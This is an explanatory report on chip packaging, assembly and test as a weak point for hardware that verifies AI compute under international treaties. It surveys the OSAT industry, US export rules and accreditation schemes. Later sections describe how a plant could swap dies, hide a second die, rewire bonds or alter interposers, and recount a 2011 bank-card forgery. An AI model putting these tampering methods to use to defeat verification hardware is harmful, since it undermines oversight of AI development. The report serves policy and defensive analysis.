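# Packaging, assembly and test as a trust point for treaty verification chips

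## What happens to a chip between the wafer and the sealed package

Chipmakers build integrated circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Each wafer carries many copies of the same circuit, and each copy, once a machine cuts it free, is called a die. A bare die is fragile and has nothing that a circuit board can connect to, so chips go through a second stage of cutting, mounting, wiring, sealing and testing, which the industry calls the back end. Some chipmakers do this work in their own plants, while many others pay a contractor known as an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT).

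The back end matters to AI arms control because several proposals for checking compliance rely on a verification chip, which measures or reports on AI computation so that another state can check it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot check that rivals do the same. The state whose computing is checked is the prover, and the state that relies on the check is the verifier. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call their version a "guarantee processor". It would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure and watch an AI accelerator, the processor that does the heavy arithmetic of AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, also includes a scheme that uses special-purpose verification hardware in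 data centres, and according to the report a few years of serious effort could be enough. Baker and colleagues caution that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of these technologies.

### One small chip, from wafer test to shipment

OpenTitan, an open-source project for security chips, publishes its production flow, so its chip is a convenient example. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) also names OpenTitan as a possible basis for an internationally trusted design.

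The first test takes place while the dies are still on the wafer. A card of fine needles touches each die's metal pads, and a machine sends in power and signals. Much of the testing uses scan chains, extra circuitry that lets a tester read and set the chip's internal state, often through a standard port called JTAG. In OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, the tester unlocks the die with a token, calibrates its analog parts, runs the tests and writes an identity number into fuses, a permanent memory that can be written only once. The tester can then lock the die before it goes to the packaging plant. Under OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, a locked die does nothing useful until someone supplies another token.

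Machines next grind the back off the wafer, which starts out about three-quarters of a millimetre thick so that it can survive fabrication, until most of that thickness is gone. A blade or laser then cuts along the lanes between the dies. The memory maker SK hynix describes a different order for very thin wafers, in which the plant cuts partway through the wafer, then grinds it, then stretches the tape underneath until the dies separate. Either way, the plant ends up with separate dies on sticky tape, each a few millimetres across if the product is a small security chip. Only the number in a die's fuses and a computer file still link it to its original position on the wafer.

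In the next step, die attach, a robotic arm lifts each good die off the tape and fixes it to a base, either a metal frame or a substrate (a miniature circuit board). With wire bonding, the die sits face up, and the plant then runs thin gold or copper wires from pads along its edges to contacts on the base. With flip chip, the plant adds solder bumps across the die's face before dicing, then turns the die over and melts the bumps onto matching pads, which attaches and connects it in one operation. Fast processors use flip chip because it allows more and shorter connections. It also hides the circuit side of the die against the substrate, whereas the circuit side of a wire-bonded die stays visible under a microscope until the plant seals it.

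Sealing, or encapsulation, usually means moulding black epoxy around the die and its wires. A laser then marks a part number and batch code on top. After this, a buyer can see only the package and its markings, which anyone with a laser can copy. *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026) cites a 2012 US Senate investigation that found over 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in military systems, some of them in the mission computers of fighter jets.

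Assembly can damage a chip that worked on the wafer, so the packaged chip goes through another electrical test, called the final test. The tester sends a token to unlock the chip's internal test circuits again. If the chip passes, another token moves it into a production state, with test and debug functions off.

Now the chip can receive its keys. OpenTitan supports two methods. In the first, a guarded server on the factory floor generates the chip's secrets and encrypts them so that only that chip can decrypt them. In the second, the chip generates its own secrets from an on-chip source of randomness and exports only a public key. With either method, the server signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. Everything later depends on that certificate, including attestation, in which the chip gives a remote party a signed statement about its identity and software.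 The tester loads the factory software, the server files the certificate in a registry, and the chip ships. Other projects carry out these steps in a different order or place. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, for another open-source security design, describes the whole sequence as if it happens at final test but leaves the choice of stage to the manufacturer.

OpenTitan's flow trusts neither the foundry (the plant that makes the wafers) nor the OSAT (the company that packages and tests the chips) with secrets. Before the server signs anything, it checks that the object in the test socket is a genuine chip, and that check relies on the foundry and the OSAT not colluding. This seems a reasonable assumption for a company that buys from two independent suppliers, but a much weaker one if both plants answer to the same government. The flow also assumes that the chip's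 maker, who controls the signing key, signs honestly, which is one of the things in dispute between rival states.

### How an AI accelerator differs

An accelerator goes through similar steps with far more parts. Nvidia's H100, an earlier flagship, joins a graphics processor and high-bandwidth memory as if they were a single chip, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Semiconductor Packaging War Triggered by NVIDIA GPUs*. The memory comes as stacks of dies, which sit beside the processor on an interposer, a layer of wiring, often made of silicon, that connects dies inside a package. Designers now also split processors into chiplets, small dies meant to be combined with others in one package.

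The work is also split between firms. In Semiconductor Engineering's *What Goes Wrong In Advanced Packages*, Alan Liao of the test-equipment firm FormFactor describes a typical arrangement in which one company provides the memory, another provides the processor, and the packaging house supplies the interposer and assembles the package. Each piece has its own test, and Liao says it is unclear who should take responsibility when the finished package fails. According to the article, inspectors and testers may also be unable to reach every piece. The packaging house therefore adds its own silicon, and a state that had checked the main processor die perfectly would have checked only one of dozens of pieces of silicon.

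The location of the verification chip is still undecided. Petrie and Aarne consider a block on the accelerator's main die, a separate chiplet, and a stand-alone part that replaces something already on the board, such as the network controller. A block on the main die is hard to remove, but they estimate that accelerators with built-in guarantee hardware would need 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of the manufacturer's work to displace the others at the frontier. A stand-alone part could arrive sooner, but it would go through packaging, assembly and test separately, and they note that hardware added after manufacture may need extra supply-chain security.

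### What each side is afraid of

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes the worst case for a treaty between rivals. The prover is a government working with all its domestic companies to break the rules undetected. The verifier is a similar alliance that wants to steal the prover's model weights, code and training data. With a verification chip, the verifier therefore fears false reports, while the prover fears that the chip will leak secrets. The prover's fear is reasonable, because a chip with access to enough of a computation to report on it also has access to enough to reveal it. Petrie and Aarne raise a related worry about backdoors that would let an outsider restrict or switch off the prover's machines.

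Who packages the chip decides which fear is the sharper one.

| Who packages the chip | What the verifier fears | What the prover fears |
|---|---|---|
| Prover | A substitute die or altered package that reports compliance whatever the accelerator does | Little from the packaging; a backdoor in the die, if the verifier's side designed or made it |
| Verifier | Little from the packaging; tampering after delivery, since the chip sits in the prover's data centre | A hidden extra die or altered wiring that leaks secrets or can shut machines down |
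| Third party | That the prover has bribed, pressured or infiltrated the plant | That the verifier has done so, or that the third party spies for itself |

The two fears also differ in how many compromised chips would justify them. Aarne and Petrie think that evading limits on AI development would require compromising many chips, that a few would be enough for some deployment violations, and that exfiltrating a powerful model may take only one. A plant that lets through one compromised chip in ten thousand might therefore be acceptable to the verifier of a training limit but not to the prover.

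### Why trust in the wafer does not carry over

Most work on chip assurance looks at design and fabrication, with some justification. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) puts the risk of a hardware Trojan, a deliberate hidden change to a chip or its package, mostly in the early stages of design and manufacturing. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for the German government's cybersecurity agency, reproduces a classification that includes testing, assembly and packaging among the stages where an attacker could insert one. It also reports that, as of January 2023, nobody had confirmed a Trojan in the wild from any stage. Concern about these later stages therefore rests on what an attacker could do, since there is no known attack on a treaty chip.

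The wafer leaves the foundry for an assembly and test plant that often belongs to another company (an OSAT). Radical Notion's *CWE-1297*, a copy of an entry in a public catalogue of design weaknesses, warns that a chip enters the OSAT in a "much more vulnerable pre-production stage", with many debug and test modes accessible. Any cameras, inspectors or locked machines that guarded the wafer at the foundry no longer protect it.

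Dies on a wafer come from the same set of masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern, so a Trojan in the masks appears in every die. Inspectors can therefore learn a good deal about the other dies by taking a few apart. After dicing, each die is handled separately, and an attacker can target a single chip bound for a particular data centre by die substitution, replacing the genuine die with another that passes as it. A clean sample from the rest of the batch would be no evidence against such a substitution.

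Finally, epoxy seals the die inside the package. After that, the outside of the package shows nothing about the silicon, and final test measures only behaviour. An attacker who knows the test can build a substitute that behaves correctly while it is being tested. In the OpenTitan flow, the keys go in after sealing, so if a substitute gets past the check for genuine chips, the factory gives it a valid certificate. Its signed reports then look as valid as those from a genuine chip.

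Opinions differ on how far inspection can repair this. Cankaya would never trust a chip, even after inspecting it, unless the relying party had both fabricated and assembled it at home. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) find in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single technique gives enough protection, but they think that layering techniques, with the strictest protection for the most critical chips, could make trust in hardware measurable.

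### Cheaters who do not want to be caught

A treaty may not need perfect security. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell define a covert adversary as one who will cheat only if the chance of being caught is low enough. They think this is a good model of business, politics and diplomacy, where exposure is damaging. A protocol meets their definition with deterrence factor ε, a number between 0 and 1, if the honest parties catch any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. In their basic protocol, one party sends two scrambled copies of a circuit, and the other opens one at random, checks it, and uses the one still closed. Someone who spoils one copy has an even chance of being caught, so ε is 1/2, and with ten copies it rises to 9/10.

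The same method can be used on chips, but opening a chip destroys it, so a nine-in-ten chance of catching a bad one means destroying nine chips for every one that goes into service. The examiner must also recognise a bad chip on opening it, which takes only arithmetic for a scrambled circuit but is much harder for silicon. Random checks on a small fraction of chips destroy far fewer and work well against a cheater who needs thousands of bad chips, but they do little to protect a prover who fears a single bad chip.

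Cankaya applies the idea to treaties. Cheating is no longer worthwhile when the probability of detection times the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Deterrence is weaker because an attacker can rehearse in secret on copies of the equipment and use only the attacks that work, and because a mismatch does not show whether malice or a malfunction caused it. In packaging, malfunction is often a plausible explanation, since dies crack and solder joints fail even in plants where nobody is cheating.

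This kind of deterrence needs tamper evidence, meaning that interference leaves a trace a later inspection can find. A tamper-evident package can still be opened. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for checking what a state has already computed. For a promise about future use, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator when someone breaks in, because a state that has decided to quit the treaty openly will not care about leaving traces.

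There are six main approaches to the back-end problem. Aarne and Petrie propose sending staff from both blocs, along with independent testers, into the plants. This is close to joint custody, in which neither side can handle an item without the other seeing it. Another approach is to examine finished chips with X-rays and microscopes. Engineers can also try to bind each die to its package with a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit or material whose random manufacturing variation serves as an identity or key. A swapped die would then no longer match. Arms control offers tags, which uniquely identify an object, and seals, which show whether someone has opened it. A state could instead do its own assembly at home, using wire bonds, for the chips it relies on. Cankaya proposes that the two sides do without shared chips and compare results from separate hardware that each side trusts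 independently.

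## Where chips are assembled and tested, and who checks the plants

All six approaches have to work in or around existing plants, most of which are in Asia. The industry association SEMI and the consultancy TechSearch International keep a database of assembly and test sites worldwide. The 2025 edition covers 750 sites, 70 more than the year before, according to SEMI's *Expanded Coverage and Enhanced Data Structure Provide Heightened Clarity*. Some belong to chipmakers that package their own products, and OSATs run the rest.

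### The contractors

DIGITIMES's *Global OSAT industry, 2026* projects that revenue from outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) rose 11.6% to $45.92 billion in 2025, and forecasts 12.8% growth for 2026. Zeng (2026), in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*, a release from the market researcher IDC, expects 15% and estimates that firms based in Taiwan and China together hold over 70% of the market.

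TrendForce's *Top 10 OSAT Companies of 2024 Revealed* (2025) ranks ASE of Taiwan first, with revenue of $18.54 billion, nearly 45% of the top ten's total. The American company Amkor is second with $6.32 billion. The Chinese firms JCET and Tongfu come next, with $5 billion and $3.32 billion, according to SemiMedia's *Top 10 OSAT vendors post modest growth in 2024*. JCET's revenue grew by 19.3% while Amkor's fell by 2.8%, and Evertiq's *Chinese firms gain ground in 2024 top 10 OSAT ranking* (2025) also reports double-digit growth for HT-Tech, another Chinese firm.

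ASE's lead is probably smaller than it looks, because the company also assembles whole electronic products for other brands. TechInsights' *Company Earnings* (2026) attributes only 61% of its revenue to assembly, test and materials. TrendForce's total for ten firms is slightly more than the roughly $41.1 billion that DIGITIMES's figures imply for the entire industry in 2024, which suggests that the ranking includes ASE's other business. Still, ASE's packaging and test business grew by 23% in 2025, while TechInsights reports that Amkor's revenue rose 6% to $6.7 billion. Other Taiwanese firms are growing too. Chen (2026), in *Charts*, counts 24 listed packaging and test companies in Taiwan, with combined revenue of about $24.1 billion in the first eight months of 2026, up 27.1% from a year earlier, or 25.4% without ASE.

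These rankings go by headquarters, which is a poor guide to where a chip physically travels. Tritto's *Mapping ASEAN's position in the global semiconductor industry* (2025) names Malaysia and Singapore as Southeast Asia's leaders in high-value production and testing, with Vietnam and Thailand quickly adding assembly and packaging plants. Z2Data's *Which Countries Does the World Rely On for Chip Assembly & Packaging?* compares countries by how many different parts they package. Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines are all in the top five for analog and mixed-signal chips, while China has an outsized share of the simplest components, such as diodes and single transistors. Because this comparison measures variety rather than volume, it is better evidence of which countries have packaging skills than of how many chips pass through them.

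### Advanced packaging is mostly one company

Most of those plants do ordinary packaging, the kind a small security chip needs. Accelerators, which contain dozens of pieces of silicon, need advanced packaging. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes the leading AI processors, dominates this work as well, with a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). 蕃新聞's *AI命脈掌握在台灣！《紐時》揭台積電先進封裝獨霸95％ 美對台依賴達空前* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times report, gives TSMC about 95% of the advanced packaging market. Domino Theory's *Taiwanese packaging ecosystem adjusts to AI boom* gives 90%. The exact share depends on what counts as advanced, but TSMC packages nearly all leading AI chips.

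TSMC cannot keep up with demand. Domino Theory cites a shortfall of about 20% in June 2026, and Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month. TSMC sends some of the work to ASE, chiefly testing dies on the wafer and mounting joined dies onto the substrate. Zeng expects ASE to grow next in final test and complete packaging. Guarding the assembly of an accelerator would therefore often require watching two companies.

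A stand-alone verification chip would not need advanced packaging, so its designers could choose any plant that does wire bonding or ordinary flip chip. Even the United States, with about 3% of the world's advanced packaging, had 25 OSATs and enough capacity for older kinds of package, according to *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023). A verification function built into the accelerator would have to be packaged wherever the accelerator is, which today usually means Taiwan. Petrie and Aarne leave open which design to use, and that choice affects whose territory the chip passes through.

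### New plants and their dates

Even dies made at TSMC's Arizona plant are sent to Taiwan for packaging. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, reported in July 2026 that this was still true of Nvidia's Blackwell processors. ETtoday's *AI真正「關鍵環節」曝光 紐時：美國更依賴台積電了* (2026), another summary of the New York Times report, puts the American share of all chip packaging at about 3%. It also reports that the Trump administration effectively ended a planned packaging research centre in Arizona, for which the Biden administration had provided $1.1 billion.

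Private money is now going into the gap:

- Amkor is building a packaging and test campus in Peoria, Arizona. Production is due to start in early 2028 and the investment could reach $7 billion, according to 3DTested's *Amkor breaks ground on Arizona advanced packaging campus*.
- In June 2026 TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement on packaging and testing in the United States, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026) reports. TSMC will buy these services from Amkor, according to TrendForce's *TSMC, Amkor Sign 10-Year Arizona Advanced Packaging Pact* (2026).
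- In July Nvidia agreed to pay Amkor in advance to help it expand American capacity, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands*.
- TSMC aims to have CoWoS and 3D stacking running in Arizona by 2029, a company executive told the New York Times, as 蕃新聞 relays.

Taiwan's OSATs are also expanding abroad. *Taiwan OSATs expand non-China capacity with US and SEA push* (Wang, 2026) lists ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, KYEC, Greatek and Tong Hsing among the firms adding capacity outside both Taiwan and China this year. India is a newer entrant. The American memory maker Micron began building an assembly and test plant in Gujarat in 2023, and the Indian conglomerate Tata began one in Assam in 2024.

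If these dates hold, by about 2029 an accelerator could go from wafer to finished package without leaving the United States. This would help Washington trust the chips in its own data centres. It would not help a Chinese verifier, because a rival would have fabricated, packaged and tested the chip entirely on its own soil. At present such a chip at least passes through a third place. The Indian plants could be another, although Beijing might not regard India as neutral, given the two countries' border dispute.

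### Why neutral ground is hard to find

Two rival blocs might want a plant that neither controls to package their verification chips. Taiwan has the most expertise, but China claims the island and Taiwan depends on American military support, so each side could plausibly suspect the other of having influence there.

Malaysia looks more promising, since it is on good terms with both powers, but some of its plants belong to Chinese or American companies. In 2016 AMD, the American processor designer, sold 85% of its assembly and test plants in Penang, Malaysia, and Suzhou, China, to Tongfu. Since then, a majority Chinese-owned plant in Penang has packaged American processors. American companies own other plants nearby. An American verifier would have doubts about the Chinese-owned plant and a Chinese verifier about the American-owned ones, even though they all operate under Malaysian law. Singapore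 and Vietnam have the same problem to varying degrees, since much of their capacity also belongs to foreign firms.

A packager in a neutral country usually needs American or Chinese chip designers as customers, and often both. US export rules also apply to many chips that foreign plants make with American technology, so the US government can restrict what those plants ship. The Chinese government has comparable power over any company with large factories or sales in China.

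The same contractor can easily work for both sides. SemiMedia attributes part of Tongfu's 2024 growth to strong business from AMD. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, advises Chinese designers to move their packaging to non-Chinese OSATs that the US government has approved. A treaty could make use of this overlap, because a firm with large customers in both blocs would lose a great deal if either caught it altering chips, and that kind of penalty deters a covert adversary. The penalty may not deter the firm, however, if its own government orders it to cooperate.

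Concentration does reduce the amount of inspection needed, because observers can watch a few buildings far more easily than 750. A handful of advanced packaging sites handle nearly all accelerators, so a treaty that could get observers into those sites would cover most of the world's frontier AI chips. But the sites are short of capacity, and neither TSMC nor its customers would welcome anything that slowed production.

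### How Washington made packagers vouch for chips

Governments have started to rely on packagers in this way. The clearest example is a US export-control rule of January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The Bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, wants to keep powerful AI chips out of China. A foundry sees only the dies it makes, so a customer could order a die just under the performance limit, then pay an OSAT to combine it with others into a package well over the limit. The Bureau considered this a real risk because it had seen persistent attempts to get around its controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

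Under the rule, a foundry or OSAT that wants to export a logic chip from a modern process (roughly, the 16/14-nanometre generation or later) must presume that it is a controlled data-centre chip and needs a licence. The exporter can rebut that presumption if the Bureau has approved or authorised the chip's designer. It can also do so if the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests to the number of transistors in the finished package, or if an approved OSAT packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

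The limit is 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The packager estimates the count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process fits 100 million, a die of 200 square millimetres counts as 20 billion, but two such dies in one package count as 40 billion and exceed the 30 billion limit. The OSAT is in a good position to know how many dies a package contains because it put them there.

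The first list of approved OSATs had 24 companies, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung, Intel and TSMC itself. Officials chose them after reviewing public and government information on matters such as export-control compliance and ownership. For later applicants, the reviewing committee also considers whether it needs to visit the site. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China cannot apply because the Bureau considers them "at risk of facing significant pressure to provide inaccurate information". A Chinese official could reject every American company on the list for the same reason.

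Approval applies to the company, but TSMC appears to have been stricter. According to CSIS, it reportedly stopped shipping orders for packaging in Chinese plants, even those owned by an approved OSAT. If so, TSMC, which knows the business well, decided that location mattered as well as ownership.

The rule is limited as a model for a treaty because the packager attests to roughly how much computing power a package contains, while a verification chip needs an attestation that nothing in the package is wrong. At the density in the example above, a hidden die of one square millimetre would add 0.1 billion transistors, far too few to matter against a ceiling of 30 billion, so an OSAT could make a truthful attestation about a package with a spying device inside. A treaty could still borrow the procedure, in which a government names the packagers it trusts, makes them sign for each product and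 can remove them from the list.

The text of the rule has changed little since. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a correction in February 2025. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a companion rule on worldwide sales of AI chips, but the announcement did not change the packaging provisions. Under the rule's timetable, the conditions for designers became stricter on April 13, 2026. Until then, a designer based in Taiwan or a listed partner country could count as authorised by giving the foundry information to pass on to the Bureau. Now it must also apply for full approval, and its temporary status expires 180 days after it applies. Designers who fail to get approval will depend more on the word of an approved packager.

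NIST, also part of the US government, takes a different view of the back end. It rules out Trojan insertion once packaging begins, although its own list of stages counts packaging as part of manufacturing. It still says companies must secure testing, because a corrupt tester could let chips with Trojans through.

### Accreditation and site audits

The US Defense Department has long accredited "trusted suppliers" for its own sensitive chips through an agency called the Defense Microelectronics Activity. The agency accredits suppliers separately for design, mask-making, fabrication, packaging and test. They must maintain an unbroken chain of custody, prevent tampering and protect the chips from reverse engineering. Department policy requires accredited suppliers for custom military chips in its more critical systems. The department acknowledges, by accrediting packagers separately, that a trusted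 foundry is not enough. But the scheme works because a single government sets the standard, vets the people and buys the product, and no treaty between rivals would have such an authority.

Smart cards offer a more international precedent. Makers commonly have chips for bank cards and passports evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of IT products. A licensed laboratory does the evaluation and a national body issues the certificate. At the higher assurance levels, evaluators also visit the sites where the maker develops and produces the chip. They look at who can enter, how staff account for every die, how the plant destroys rejects and how chips travel between sites. Makers can reuse the results of a site audit for several products.

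These audits come closest to what a treaty inspector would do at an assembly plant, but they may not include the plant. The security profile that many smart-card chipmakers use lets the maker formally deliver the product either before packaging, as wafers or loose dies, or afterward. If the maker delivers it before packaging, the evaluation does not cover packaging. A buyer has to read the certification documents to find out which option the maker chose. The auditors also examine procedures on particular days, with the cooperation of a company that wants to pass. They do not assume that the plant's own government is trying to deceive them.

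China has adopted a version of the Common Criteria as a national standard, but it is not part of the arrangement under which the United States and some thirty other countries recognise one another's certificates. Chinese and American inspectors could therefore start from similar checklists, but neither side has had to accept the other's findings.

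## How a chip can be swapped or altered during packaging

Staff at an assembly plant receive finished dies, so they cannot redraw the circuit, but they can replace a die, put something beside it or change what it connects to. Sisejkovic and colleagues give the examples of adding a malicious hardware block, altering the pins and fitting an antenna inside the package.

Sisejkovic and colleagues score each stage of the supply chain by the effort and impact of an attack. Effort is κ/τ, where κ runs from 1 to 5 and measures how much reverse engineering the attacker must do to understand the target, and τ is 2 on untrusted premises and 1 on trusted ones. Impact is τ × δ, where δ is 2 if the attacker can edit the design directly and 1 if not. An assembly plant has to work backwards from a finished chip (κ = 4) and cannot edit the design (δ = 1), so it scores 2 for effort and 2 for impact. A foundry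 that tampers with the layout files scores 1.5 for effort and 4 for impact. They conclude that outside design houses and foundries pose the greatest threat and that most research should focus on them.

A verification chip fits this ranking badly. Rival states would probably want a published design, like OpenTitan's, so that each could check it. That would leave an attacker little to reverse-engineer. An attacker who replaces the whole die also controls everything on the new one, which is at least as useful to them as editing the design. With κ = 1 and δ = 2, the scores become 0.5 and 4, the same as the study's worst case, a dishonest design house. The formulas leave out the cost of fabricating the substitute die, a cost that would stop most criminals but not a state with its own foundries.

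### Swapping the die

The plant could swap the chip when the robotic arm picks dies off the tape. Anyone who handles loose dies on their way from the foundry could also swap one, and someone could later exchange the finished part for another in the same kind of package. If the swap works, the attacker controls every report that the chip signs.

The main obstacle to swapping a chip is the certificate. The substitute must either pass the factory's check for genuine chips or carry a key extracted from a genuine chip. A state that controls both the foundry and the packager could arrange for the substitute to pass the check.

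Some swaps use existing dies. *ToSHI*, a study by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues of threats to packages that combine several dies, describes how a counterfeiter might sell used dies as new, sell dies that a foundry made beyond the customer's order, or pass off dies that failed their tests as good. Counterfeiters can also re-mark a part, replacing its printed label with a better one so that a commercial chip appears to be "military-grade".

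Re-marking would not fool a verifier who checks signatures and ignores labels, but it might help a cheating state slip an old version of the chip, with a known security flaw, into a shipment of the current version. A cheating state could also use failed dies. Vashistha and colleagues note that an out-of-specification die may work but be open to attack. For instance, a die with a faulty source of randomness might generate guessable keys, and the plant could say it had missed the fault.

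Swapping a die leaves the plant with a leftover genuine die, which it has to hide or destroy while making the scrap records agree. An observer who counts dies in and packages out therefore has some chance of noticing. Anyone who opens the package and images the silicon can see the substitute, though a careful copy of a published layout might differ from the original only in a small area. Inspectors who open a few samples are likely to detect the swap of a whole shipment, but unlikely to detect a single swapped chip.

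### Hiding a second chip beside the first

An attacker who adds an extra die can leave the genuine one in place and working. The genuine die has the right key, passes its tests and gives correct signatures, while the hidden die sits on the connections between the genuine one and the outside world. *Physical Assurance for Heterogeneous Integration*, by Xi, Khan and colleagues, calls such malicious components package-level hardware Trojans, to distinguish them from changes to the transistors.

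A prover's plant could add an extra die to feed the verification chip false measurements, and a verifier's plant could add one to send secrets out through the chip's existing connection. The extra die needs power and a place to connect, so it leaves wires or bumps that the drawings do not show, and it may add thickness or change the chip's power consumption. Each altered unit needs extra assembly steps, so the method suits a few chosen chips better than a batch of thousands.

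Several parties can also divide the work of an attack. Sisejkovic and colleagues describe one in which a design house hides a circuit triggered by a radio signal, the assembly plant adds the antenna, and an insider installs the chip in a particular aircraft. They argue that such cooperation might be more likely than one attacker doing everything, despite the planning it takes. A government that can give orders to every company in the chain would find this cooperation easier to arrange.

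### The modified French payment cards

Criminals have built and used a two-chip device of this kind. In *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results*, Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues (2015) describe their forensic analysis of forged bank cards that appeared in 2011. They believed this was the most sophisticated smart-card fraud encountered until then.

The forgers exploited a flaw in the payment protocol that Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues, in *Chip and PIN is Broken*, had published the year before. A chip-card payment has three steps:

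1. The card shows the terminal a digital signature proving which bank issued it.
2. The customer types a PIN, the terminal passes it to the card, and the card replies that it is right or wrong.
3. The card computes a code over the details of the transaction, using a key that it shares with the bank, and the bank checks the code.

Cryptography protects the signature and the transaction code, but not the card's reply to the PIN check. The card sends the same short number every time the PIN is right, so any device between the card and the terminal can send it.

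Later checks can also miss the deception. The terminal's report to the bank mainly lists ways the PIN check can fail, and the terminal detected no failure. The card never received a PIN, so it proceeds as if the terminal could not ask for one, which is allowed. The card's own message often records that no PIN check took place, but the terminal cannot read that part. The bank can read it but does not know that the terminal treated the PIN as verified. Murdoch and colleagues carried out the attack at a live terminal with several real cards. Their equipment was a fake card wired to a $189 circuit board, a laptop and an $8 card reader.

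The forgers built the same attack into a card. They cut the chip out of a stolen card, wired it to the chip of a FUNcard, a programmable card that hobbyists use, and set both into the plastic body of another stolen card. Only the FUNcard chip touched the terminal. It relayed messages between the terminal and the stolen chip, which authenticated itself and authorised the payment as it would for its owner. When the terminal sent the PIN, the FUNcard did not pass it on and replied that it was correct, so any PIN would work.

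In slides also titled *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results*, Ferradi reports 40 modified cards, 7,000 transactions and a net loss of under €600,000, or at most about €15,000 per card.

The fraud was discovered in May 2011, when the French banks' card organisation noticed that a dozen cards stolen in France some months earlier were being used in Belgium, which should have been impossible without the PINs. According to SecurityWeek's *Fraudsters Stole $680,000 Via MitM Attack on EMV Cards*, investigators compared the times and places of the payments with the SIM cards present nearby. This led them to a 25-year-old woman, and the police later arrested other members of the gang, including the engineer who had made the cards.

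The laboratory then had to work out what the cards were. Ferradi lists the signs on the one that the court had seized:

- The plastic was deformed around the chip, as happens when someone heats a card to loosen the glue.
- The chip module had the word "FUN" engraved on it and glue around it, and the card was 0.4 to 0.7 millimetres too thick.
- The card number, name and expiry date that the chip reported did not match the ones embossed on the plastic.
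- X-rays showed a second module and soldered wires that an ordinary FUNcard does not have.

The engineer had locked the FUNcard, so the analysts could not read its program. Instead, they recorded the forgery's power consumption. The trace showed the FUNcard relaying ordinary commands to the stolen chip and passing back the answers, but answering the PIN command without relaying it. With the judge's permission, the analysts then cut the card open and confirmed the wiring. The analysis took three months of full-time work.

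The gang reworked finished cards by hand, crudely enough that a careful person could spot the changes with the naked eye. A packaging plant could seal a second die under the same epoxy as the first, leaving no warped plastic or stray glue. But the forgers also had an unusually easy target, because they only had to fake one unprotected message. SecurityWeek reports the researchers' view that protocol changes, namely a newer authentication mode and checks in the payment network, have since made the attack impossible.

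A verification chip could have a similar gap at its input. Its signature protects a report once the chip has written it, but doesn't protect the measurements the chip receives. If a hidden die can reach the wires carrying those measurements, it could alter them, and the genuine chip would put a valid signature on a false report. Designers could have the accelerator sign its measurements too, although the accelerator's keys would then need the same protection. A better protocol would also do little for the prover, who worries about a hidden die that intercepts and leaks data without forging anything.

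### Changing the wires, the base or the epoxy

An attacker may be able to alter a chip by changing its wiring, without adding any silicon. In wire bonding, a machine follows a program that sets which pad on the die connects to which contact on the base. Anyone who can change the program can join two signals, leave a tamper sensor unconnected, or expose a pad that the designer meant to keep inaccessible. The pads most useful to an attacker lead to the test circuits. Halder and Ray, in *Securing the Interconnect in Heterogeneous 3DICs*, include hidden test pins and covert rewiring among the changes that an untrusted assembly house could make.

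An extra bond wire is one of the easier alterations to find, because a small security chip has few enough wires to count on an X-ray. A technician could program the bonding machine to add one to a single chip or to a whole run. Flip-chip packages put the connections in the substrate, which has copper tracks on several layers and often comes from another supplier. Since that supplier prints every substrate from the same artwork, a change to the tracks would normally appear in a whole batch, and an inspector with the original drawings could find it by taking one substrate apart.

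An attacker could also tamper with the moulding material. Xi and colleagues point out that altering the epoxy takes little specialist knowledge and can leave the gap under a die unevenly filled, so that the chip fails early. This could help a prover who wants verification chips to break down often enough that gaps in the reporting seem normal, although it would not let anyone forge a report. The failures would look much like the result of poor manufacturing.

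### Altering the interposer

In packages with an interposer, almost every signal from one die to another passes through a layer that neither die's maker controls. A passive interposer contains only wiring. An attacker can reroute or tap its lines, but the tap has to lead to something that can use the signal, such as an extra die or a spare pin. An active interposer also contains transistors and could hold the entire Trojan.

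Vashistha and colleagues compare cases in which different companies are untrusted. If an untrusted foundry makes the interposer and a trusted plant assembles the package, the foundry can alter the wiring to cause failures or leaks, and can add circuits to an active interposer. If the foundry and the assembler are both untrusted, they can see much more of the design and hide a Trojan better. A state whose rival packages the chip alone is in roughly this second position.

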